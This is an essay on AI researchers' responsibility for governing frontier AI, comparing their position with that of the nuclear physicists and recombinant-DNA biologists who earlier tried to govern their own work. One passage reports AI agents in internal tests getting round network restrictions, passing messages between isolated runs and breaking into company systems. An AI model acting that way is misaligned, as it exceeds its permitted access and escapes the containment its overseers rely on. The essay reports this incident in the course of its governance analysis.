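# The Role of AI Researchers in Governing the Advanced AI They Build

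## AI researchers, the decisions they touch, and the case for special responsibility

AI researchers are the people who design, train, test or study artificial intelligence systems. AI governance is the set of decisions, rules and institutions that determine which systems companies build and how people use them. Researchers take part in governance when they produce the measurements that executives and regulators rely on, advise either group, tell the public what their employers would rather keep private, or stop working. Few of them hold any formal power over the systems they build. People dispute whether researchers still bear more responsibility for those systems than others do, because they disagree about what researchers contribute, know and control.

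### Who the researchers are

Many AI researchers work for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Capability researchers there make systems able to do more by inventing training methods, choosing data and writing the code that spreads a training run across thousands of chips. Safety researchers try to get systems to behave as intended. Evaluation staff test models for both wanted and unwanted capabilities. Other researchers work in universities, at non-profit evaluators such as METR, or in technical roles in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. People move between these groups. For example, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called for much stronger regulation, and one of its 25 authors, Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley, joined Google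 DeepMind after the group had written the manuscript.

AI researchers differ greatly in what they can see. Company staff may see unreleased models, abandoned training runs and internal incident reports, though seldom all three. Academics normally work with what companies have put on sale or published. External evaluators fall somewhere in between and depend on the company's permission. Evaluators' access may be changing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent access on the same level as employees, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

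AI companies pay far more than universities, charities and governments do. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that competition for staff in 2025 drove packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those are outliers, but *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) put the monthly cost per employee across the company at more than $100,000. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had sold US$14 billion of their shares by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, expected the listing to turn many more employees into millionaires. This money means researchers can afford to quit, but it also gives them a personal stake in the company's growth.

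### The chain of decisions

No single decision settles how a powerful AI system comes into the world. There are at least six kinds.

- What to research. Executives set the budgets, but researchers propose the projects, so an ordinary researcher probably has more say here than anywhere else. Bengio and colleagues put the share of AI publications that deal with safety at 1–3%, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
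- What to train: how large a run, on which data, in which simulated environments.
- What to use internally. A company can set a new model to work on its own code and experiments before any customer sees it.
- What to release, to whom, and with which safeguards.
- What to disclose about tests, incidents and known weaknesses.
- What the law requires. Legislators and regulators decide this, with technical advice from researchers and lobbying from the researchers' employers.

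Public argument tends to focus on the release of a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier decisions about which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor can make it inevitable. An incident at OpenAI shows why these earlier decisions matter. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. A safety rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit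 in July. Engineers make the small decisions about how seriously to take odd network traffic.

### Deciding, advising, disclosing and withholding labour

A researcher may have four different powers over any of these decisions: to make the decision, to advise whoever makes it, to disclose information to people who lacked it (such as a board, a regulator or the press), and to withhold labour by declining a task or leaving the job.

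Researchers make small decisions constantly but rarely make large ones. Anthropic is an unusually detailed example because it had to describe its structure to investors. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of the board. Other employees receive a special class of stock that votes only on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. The staff as a body therefore have a formal say in who governs the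 company, which is different from a say in whether a particular training run goes ahead.

Researchers have informal power mostly because few people can do frontier research. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. Researchers and other employees also told her that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI's spokesperson instead credited the company's own observations of its technology, and Curi notes that executives were also reacting to a political backlash, so it is hard to say how much the staff achieved. Disclosing information is riskier for employees than giving advice. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

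The powers also reinforce each other. An executive has more reason to listen to an adviser who could easily leave.

### Why stop authority differs from advice

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. It is a form of deciding, though very forceful advice is easy to mistake for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe what they are asking for: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay. Not publish concerns. Stop it."

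When people disagree, a safety researcher who can only advise has to win the argument to stop the work, usually against colleagues with a deadline, while one who has the authority to stop it can make it wait until someone resolves the objection. Before a rocket launch, controllers poll every station, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker can halt production by pulling the andon cord, and nobody may punish them for it. A person with stop authority who lets a system run must also explain that decision afterwards, whereas an adviser has done their job by giving a clear warning.

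By this standard, external evaluators control very little. They can inspect and warn, but Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no leading company that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

Formal authority is not enough either. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to show that someone has used or tested the stop. They also consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, which gives good advice more credit than their slogan suggests. Their case rests largely on analogies with older industries, and they concede that the theories they draw on do not establish that the measures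 would work. One difference from those industries seems important. A rocket that misses its launch window can usually fly later, but an AI company that halts alone may lose its place to rivals who carry on, which discourages it from using any stop.

### Four grounds for a special responsibility

Everyone has some duty to avoid causing harm, but a special responsibility falls on particular people because of their situation. Four features of a researcher's situation might create one.

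The most obvious reason to assign researchers special responsibility is that they help cause the outcome. Progress in AI comes from ideas as well as money. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year while training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient, and the gains in algorithms are directly the work of researchers. But causation alone would make many other people responsible too. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a doctrine of distributed moral responsibility, which *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies to people who build AI hacking tools. Under this doctrine, everyone who is causally relevant to an outcome bears full responsibility, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to override that default. That would seem to include the chip supplier and the power company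 as well as the researcher.

The people who cause a harm are also not always the people best able to remedy it. *Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle*, an article on drug residues in water, objects that making the polluter pay can burden people who cannot fix the harm, who can fix it only at excessive cost, or who had a good excuse for not knowing about it. It concludes that we should also ask who is best placed to prevent the harm. The capacity to act is therefore a separate reason for assigning responsibility, and it varies widely among researchers. A senior scientist who has already sold several million dollars of stock can refuse a project at much less personal risk than a new hire whose visa depends on the job.

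Knowledge is another source of responsibility, because someone who sees a hazard that others cannot see has a reason to speak that the others lack. Bengio and colleagues observed that current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that fails a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one. The people who ran the tests probably know best how far the results can be trusted. Bengio and colleagues also doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to check for themselves. These points support a duty to inform, but whether expertise confers any authority to decide is a separate question.

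The last ground for special responsibility is professional role. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018. ACM (2018) tells computing professionals that "the public good is the paramount consideration" and obliges them to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". It asks for "extraordinary care" with machine learning, and says that when nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess those risks frequently as use of the system evolves, or not deploy it. It also warns that careless reporting can itself do harm, and expects professionals to assess the situation before they report.

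ACM has little power to enforce its code. It can take remedial action against its members, but nobody needs ACM membership to train a model the way a surgeon needs a licence to operate. The code still supports the case for special responsibility because it records what the profession has publicly said it owes, and researchers who accept the trust that comes with the profession can hardly be surprised by those expectations.

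### Blame for the past and duties about the future

"Responsible" here can mean that a person deserves blame for a harm that has happened, or that they have a duty to help prevent a future one.

Blame has the stricter conditions. *Gone with the Wind*, an article on contamination from genetically modified crops, lists five that philosophers commonly use: the person acted freely, could foresee the result, did something wrong, caused the harm, and had the means to act. Foresight, wrongdoing and causation become hard to judge when the person knew little about what the action would lead to, as is common in AI research.

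Researchers can have a duty to prevent harm because of what they know or could change, even if they have done nothing wrong. *Collective forward-looking responsibility of patient advocacy organizations* describes this kind of duty as an obligation to promote a certain state of affairs, which leaves open exactly what the person must do. Distinguishing this duty from blame for past wrongdoing matters more for AI than for most technologies, because there would be little point in assigning blame after some of the harms that worry researchers, such as a permanent loss of human control.

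### The problem of many hands

Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, so if it causes a disaster, nearly all of them can truthfully say that their own part was small. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government decisions, to which many officials contribute in many ways. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to machine learning, where people can also blame the computer.

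In everyday speech the objection runs: if I hadn't done it, someone else would have. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, grants that this is often true in organisations, where one person can replace another. But it proves too much. The excuse clears one engineer by pointing to a substitute who would have been responsible instead. The substitute could have offered the same excuse, and so could the next person in line, and at the end nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. (How replaceable someone is still affects what a resignation would achieve.)

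To fix this, Thompson loosens the test of causation. Ordinarily, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. On the looser test, an act also counts if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Suppose two engineers each send a command that switches off a safety monitor, and either command is enough. Neither command was necessary, but each would have been without the other, so both engineers count as causes.

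Describing the outcome more narrowly also helps identify who is responsible. In Thompson's example, nobody in particular caused "the environmental harm from the oil spill" in the Gulf of Mexico, but an investigator may well find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, thousands of people contributed to a dangerous model, but just two of them may have decided to drop a test to meet a deadline.

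Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees go further, calling claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility "too quick" in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). They later distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different individuals are responsible for different features of it. Frontier AI development seems to be mostly a case of fragmentation, with one person answerable for the data, another for the evaluation and another for the release. This makes it laborious to trace who did what, but each person is still responsible for their part.

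Thompson accepts part of the objection, conceding that after we have apportioned all the blame we fairly can, the damage may still exceed the sum of everyone's faults. He proposes giving named people the job of overseeing the organisation's structure and changing it, or recommending changes, so that next time we know who is answerable. These people need to be both independent and well informed, and he admits that the two requirements conflict, because the best information comes from close ties with insiders. He still wants individual fault on the record, and he criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 for declining to judge individuals, which he thinks left decision-makers with an inadequate guide.

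### May researchers leave policy to others?

Another objection is that researchers must do their own jobs well, but their responsibility does not extend to policy. Employees answer to executives, executives to boards, and all of them to the law, and nobody elected the engineers. This objection has considerable merit. A researcher sees one part of a question that also involves jobs, defence and relations between countries, and a company in which any of several thousand people could veto a plan would struggle to negotiate with anyone. Some officials in Washington already complain about this. One source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

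But leaving a decision to someone else makes sense only if that person has the facts, and many of those facts come from researchers. An engineer who hides a failed test from the board, for example, is not deferring to it. Legislatures need these facts too. Bengio and colleagues proposed laws whose strict requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and how well such laws work depends on how well those capabilities are measured.

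They also argued that governance was lagging far behind the technology, so a researcher who waited for the law might wait too long. This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because researchers can reasonably leave more to the law as it becomes more adequate. State legislatures have taken up the subject, and OpenAI itself recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California, as Curi reports.

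ACM takes a middle position. It says professionals should follow the law and their employer's rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they do break it. But a professional's own ethical judgement should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to take on a piece of work. This amounts to a right to refuse work oneself, which is much weaker than a right to set the company's policy.

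An employee may reply that they could not realistically have refused. Thompson compares people who say they had no choice to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not pick his options, but he still chose between them. Limited options change what we can fairly expect of someone, and an engineer who could not have prevented a release could perhaps have objected in writing. The objection from deference therefore counts against researchers who claim to decide for everyone, but it does not justify keeping quiet about a danger or continuing work that one believes is wrong.

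### An engineer who never sees a safety test

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company finds a way to make training 10% more efficient. Her team does not handle safety tests, and she has never seen one.

Her causal contribution is clearly not negligible. At the rate Bengio and colleagues gave, training algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, so a gain of 10% is worth ln 1.1 / ln 2.5, or about 0.10 of a year, which is 38 days. Ten such gains compounded (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6) make slightly more than a year's progress. This estimate is rough because the rate is several years old and her improvement at first benefits only one company. She has contributed to a more capable model, or the same model sooner, but if an executive later overrides a failed safety test, she did not cause the override.

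Her knowledge is also partial. She knows nothing about the test results, but she knows the size of the efficiency gain, which matters for governance. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving an outside supervisor the authority to stop training runs that use more than a stated amount of computing power. After ten improvements like hers, a company could train the old model with about 39% of the computing power it used to need, so a run that once exceeded the limit might now fall below it. They also want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Her work can shorten the build without shortening the check.

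She has no authority to order a stop and little influence over a release. She can still ask her managers what review must finish before the next run begins, report the gain to the people who set the thresholds, and decline the next project if the answers are bad. The professional argument for special responsibility also applies to her, because ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals, whether or not they work on safety.

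If the model does serious harm, then, she deserves little blame. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* takes a similar view of tool-makers who could neither foresee nor prevent a harm. They may still have contributed to it causally, but the case for blaming them is weaker. On Thompson's account, though, ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. A person in charge can be responsible without having foreseen the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish fast. He wrote this about executives, and it would be harsh to hold a junior engineer to the same standard. But she can hardly claim to have no idea what faster training is for. If she works at Anthropic, her employer's core business plan, on Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, is to have AI systems improve AI systems.

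Regardless of that blame, she has a modest duty for the future. She should ask questions, report what she knows, and refuse if she must. Someone else in the company arranged the work so that the people who speed up training never see the safety results. There may be good security reasons for this, but whoever has the authority to change it bears what Thompson calls design responsibility and is more accountable than she is.

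## Earlier attempts by scientists to govern their own work

Scientists in other fields have also recognized a danger early but had little formal power over it. Nuclear physicists tried many methods between 1939 and 1946, from withholding papers to lobbying Congress. Molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974 until they had safety rules. AI researchers borrowed from both groups when they first tried to restrain their own field, but had less success.

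### How physicists kept fission secret

Early in 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Only two groups, at Columbia University in New York and in Paris, were measuring how many neutrons were released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working at Columbia, had worried about such a bomb since 1933. He and a few friends proposed a pact under which physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

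Most of the physicists they approached agreed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, found secrecy repellent but said he would follow the majority. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and that was enough to defeat the plan. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the group strongly doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, expected the results to leak anyway, and feared losing funds for nuclear power if others published first. The group's next paper, in April 1939, helped prompt official uranium research in Britain and Germany.

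A year later the physicists succeeded by going to the journals. The US government would not impose censorship, and an admiral suggested that the scientists do it themselves. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, asked editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Maurer, in *Self-Governance in Science*, calls the cooperation of *Physical Review*'s editor crucial, because nearly all nuclear physics papers passed through that journal. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that authors would keep the credit. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission.

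By then Columbia had held back Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good reactor material. German scientists measured this wrongly, turned to heavy water instead, and never got enough of it. Maurer thinks their choice largely explains why Nazi Germany never built a working reactor. Weart is more cautious, writing that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

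### Advising on a bomb they no longer controlled

By 1945 the physicists had nothing comparable to withhold. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and would soon have the weapon, so the scientists could only advise.

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, wrote to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the basic physics. Having more bombs than a rival would not bring safety either, since a rival who feared falling behind would be tempted to strike first. The remaining option was international control, which required trust that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on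 a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The scientists also argued that if international control was hopeless, the United States should delay even revealing the bomb, because other nations would start racing in earnest once they knew it worked. They expected those nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early nuclear diplomacy, notes that the scientists' warnings were more accurate than the predictions of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project.

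The scientists were right about the arms race, but they did not get a hearing. When Franck took the report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. A military censor later inked out one sentence and softened another that said military tacticians alone should not make the decision.

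Compton also sat on the government's own scientific panel, with Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory. Five days after Franck's group finished, the panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientists disagreed, but it concluded that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They also said they had no special competence in political or military problems, a disclaimer similar to one Franck's group had made. People with the same technical knowledge gave opposite answers, so that knowledge evidently did not settle the question.

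The panel's advice on military use matched what the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman, had already decided on June 1. The panel also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and invite their suggestions for cooperation. The committee recommended that Truman only mention a new kind of weapon to Russia at the Potsdam conference, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information.

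Szilard (1945) tried to reach Truman directly with *A Petition to the President of the United States*. He and 69 co-signers asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless America had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard's earlier drafts had opposed any use of the bomb.

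Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, which led to his own office. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that he held it until August before forwarding it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Oppenheimer, who had signed the panel's recommendation a month earlier, persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition at Los Alamos, arguing that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure.

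Groves also had a poll of the Chicago scientists. *Unexpected Opposition*, a short history of the petition, reports that 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military manner, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before the bomb was fully used. Someone then summarised the results as 87% in favour of some military use. An intermediary with a stake in the decision can change the meaning of scientists' advice without altering any of their answers.

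Signing the petition carried risks. Officials later compiled lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the purpose was retaliation, though no purpose appears on the lists.

### Civilian control and the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project scientists could speak in public, and Congress had not yet decided who would control atomic energy. In October 1945 the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which permitted military officers to run the new atomic commission and imposed long prison terms for sharing secrets. Its House sponsor allowed one day of hearings.

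Scientists at the four main Manhattan Project sites organised against the bill. They sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week, Garisto writes in a history for the American Physical Society. They also founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary, and won support from trade unions and the League of Women Voters. Truman dropped the bill before the end of November. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that senators then spent weeks learning nuclear physics with the scientists' help, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill.

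The Act that Truman signed in August 1946 gave the scientists civilian control, their main demand, but they lost much of the openness they had wanted. News of Soviet spying broke in February, and The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that late changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. Still, most of the same people, with the same expertise, did much better than they had with the petition once they could address voters and legislators and no general controlled their mail.

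International control also required Moscow's agreement. Oppenheimer largely drafted the American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own the materials and facilities needed for atomic weapons, instead of relying mainly on inspecting what countries owned. Oppenheimer also hoped to make reactor fuel useless for bombs by mixing in another isotope, an idea that turned out to be misguided.

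Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a presidential adviser, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons before discussing enforcement. The UN's atomic commission adopted the American plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

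Baruch's terms were probably not the only reason the plan failed. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union never showed any intention of giving up its own bomb project, and the United States would not give up its bombs until controls were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe think that mistrust and conflicting interests would have been more than enough to defeat the plan. They also observe that Baruch's appointment caught the scientists unprepared, because none of them belonged to Truman's inner circle. Scientists had supplied most of the plan's content but had no say in who negotiated it.

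### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA techniques join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside a host, usually a bacterium. By 1973 some biologists feared that a colleague might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked biologists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in a host. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines.

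Biologists largely observed the pause. Each laboratory head had direct control over whether to do the experiments, and the letter promised a meeting within months to decide what to do next.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause on certain DNA experiments with a system in which researchers would estimate how dangerous an experiment might be and match the containment to that estimate. Physical containment meant measures such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits.

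The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). Laboratories could use less of one kind if they used more of the other. For example, a researcher copying random pieces of primate DNA could use a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria, or a P3 laboratory with the safer EK3 bacteria. At EK2, no more than one in 100 million copies of the inserted DNA could survive outside the laboratory's special conditions. The NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH funding after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval. As researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, the NIH relaxed the rules.

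Critics of the Asilomar conference objected that scientists had made the decisions and that the agenda was too narrow. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, which reduced a broad question about whether and why to alter living things to a technical one about laboratory safety. J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues in *Remembering the Future* (2015) that Asilomar became a model in which scientists declare which problems are real and everyone else reacts. Maurer suspects that if truckers had asked for regulation in the same way, journalists would have accused them of trying to capture their regulators.

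In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), Berg defends the narrow agenda on the grounds that it made agreement possible. The participants could settle how to contain a bacterium in a few days, but hardly the ethics of altering human beings. He also thinks that letting journalists attend earned public trust. The first argument is a good reply to the charge of narrowness, provided that someone takes up the omitted questions later. The second is a weaker reply to the charge of exclusion, because people who can watch a meeting still have no vote in it. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research while a board of ordinary residents studied it. The board allowed the work to proceed with a few extra safeguards, which suggests that the biologists had less to fear from the public than many of them assumed.

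### AI researchers' first attempts

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre at Asilomar. They produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. More than a thousand AI researchers signed, and California's legislature endorsed the list in 2018. But the signatories did not name any experiments to postpone or a body to check compliance, so a company could endorse every principle without changing how it worked.

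AI researchers usually publish their code and trained models so that others can check the results. In February 2019, OpenAI instead published only a small version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, because its researchers worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI released larger versions in May, August and November while watching for misuse.

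In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane studied this staged release and two later experiments through 42 interviews with people in the field. Staged release depends on coordination, because withholding a model achieves little once someone else publishes an equivalent. A student in Munich announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced GPT-2, though he decided against releasing his version. In August, two young researchers from Brown University published a copy they had trained with free computing time from Google. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That outcome alone doesn't show whether the caution had given people time to prepare or the danger had been small.

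In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and sold access through an interface. The company could see how customers used the model and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Few outsiders could afford to train a copy, so this method depended less on other people's restraint. The third experiment was at the field's conferences. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work, and a year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. Shevlane found that reformers had minor successes but made slow progress overall, and met resistance from both researchers and the scientific institutions they were trying to change.

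By 2026, companies followed these norms mainly when it suited their business. Leading American companies offer their strongest models only through interfaces, which protects their revenue as well as the public. When OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety. Other developers, several of them Chinese, publish capable models for anyone to download, and OpenAI did so again in 2025. The 2017 principles have had even less effect. Each company still largely judges for itself whether its controls on self-improving systems are strict enough.

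### Which conditions for success hold for AI

Three fields are a small sample. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the nuclear case is a single observation and that one large shock could have changed its outcome, so they prefer studying how people made decisions to generalising from who won. Although the evidence is limited, four conditions seem to have mattered.

Scientists can make and keep a pact more easily in a small community, because members can find each other and notice who defects. Even so, the 1939 pact failed when the crucial experiments involved only two laboratories. AI research has far too many people for a pact of that kind, and two of them were enough to undo the withholding of GPT-2. The group is smaller at the frontier, where few companies can afford the largest training runs. Those companies could conceivably reach an agreement, but executives rather than researchers would have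 to make it.

AI research has no shared funder or gatekeeper like the NIH or *Physical Review*, both of which could make one scientist's restraint binding on the rest. This may be the most important difference. Companies fund frontier research themselves and don't need a journal's permission to release a model. Suppliers of computing power could perhaps enforce restraint, but some of them also build frontier models, and in 2019 Google gave computing time to the people copying GPT-2.

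Earlier efforts also involved commercial interests. Joliot wanted money for nuclear power, and Herbert Boyer, a biochemist who had helped to invent recombinant DNA techniques, founded the biotechnology company Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in 1976, the year of the NIH guidelines. Those guidelines bound only publicly funded laboratories, and Congress passed none of the bills that would have extended them to private firms. Berg concluded in 2008 that scientists at public institutions must act early, because it is too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. By that test AI researchers are late, though they can still withhold their labour, if not the models their employers own, as some Google employees did in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

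The remaining condition is a government willing to adopt the scientists' rules. The NIH was willing to adopt the American biologists' rules. Congress was willing to adopt the atomic scientists' rules in 1946, but the Soviet government was not. The condition is partly met for AI, since some American states have begun to legislate. International prospects look worse in some respects than they did for nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a nuclear test is easier to detect than progress in AI, and that a country gains little from more warheads once it can reliably retaliate. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having.

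## How safety decisions are made inside AI companies

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. No American agency has that power over AI models, so the developer's own procedure largely determines whether a dangerous model goes on sale. Many frontier AI companies publish this procedure as a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the frameworks share, such as conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and some internal and external oversight. Researchers have the most influence at the start of the procedure, when they design and run the tests, but executives make the final decision.

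### From test result to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. The framework deals only with severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses run into the hundreds of billions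 of dollars.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be able to automate cyberattacks. Evaluation staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. For each test, they have chosen a score in advance that suggests the model has reached a threshold. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a way to get better performance from it.

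The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or it can ask for a slower investigation, such as attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes each way the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against it, how well they work, and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests changes.

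| Step | Who acts | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports | Evaluation and safety staff | Supply the evidence |
| Review of the reports | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends, but cannot block |
| Decision | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Can release or stop |
| Oversight | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Can review the decision, which the board may reverse |

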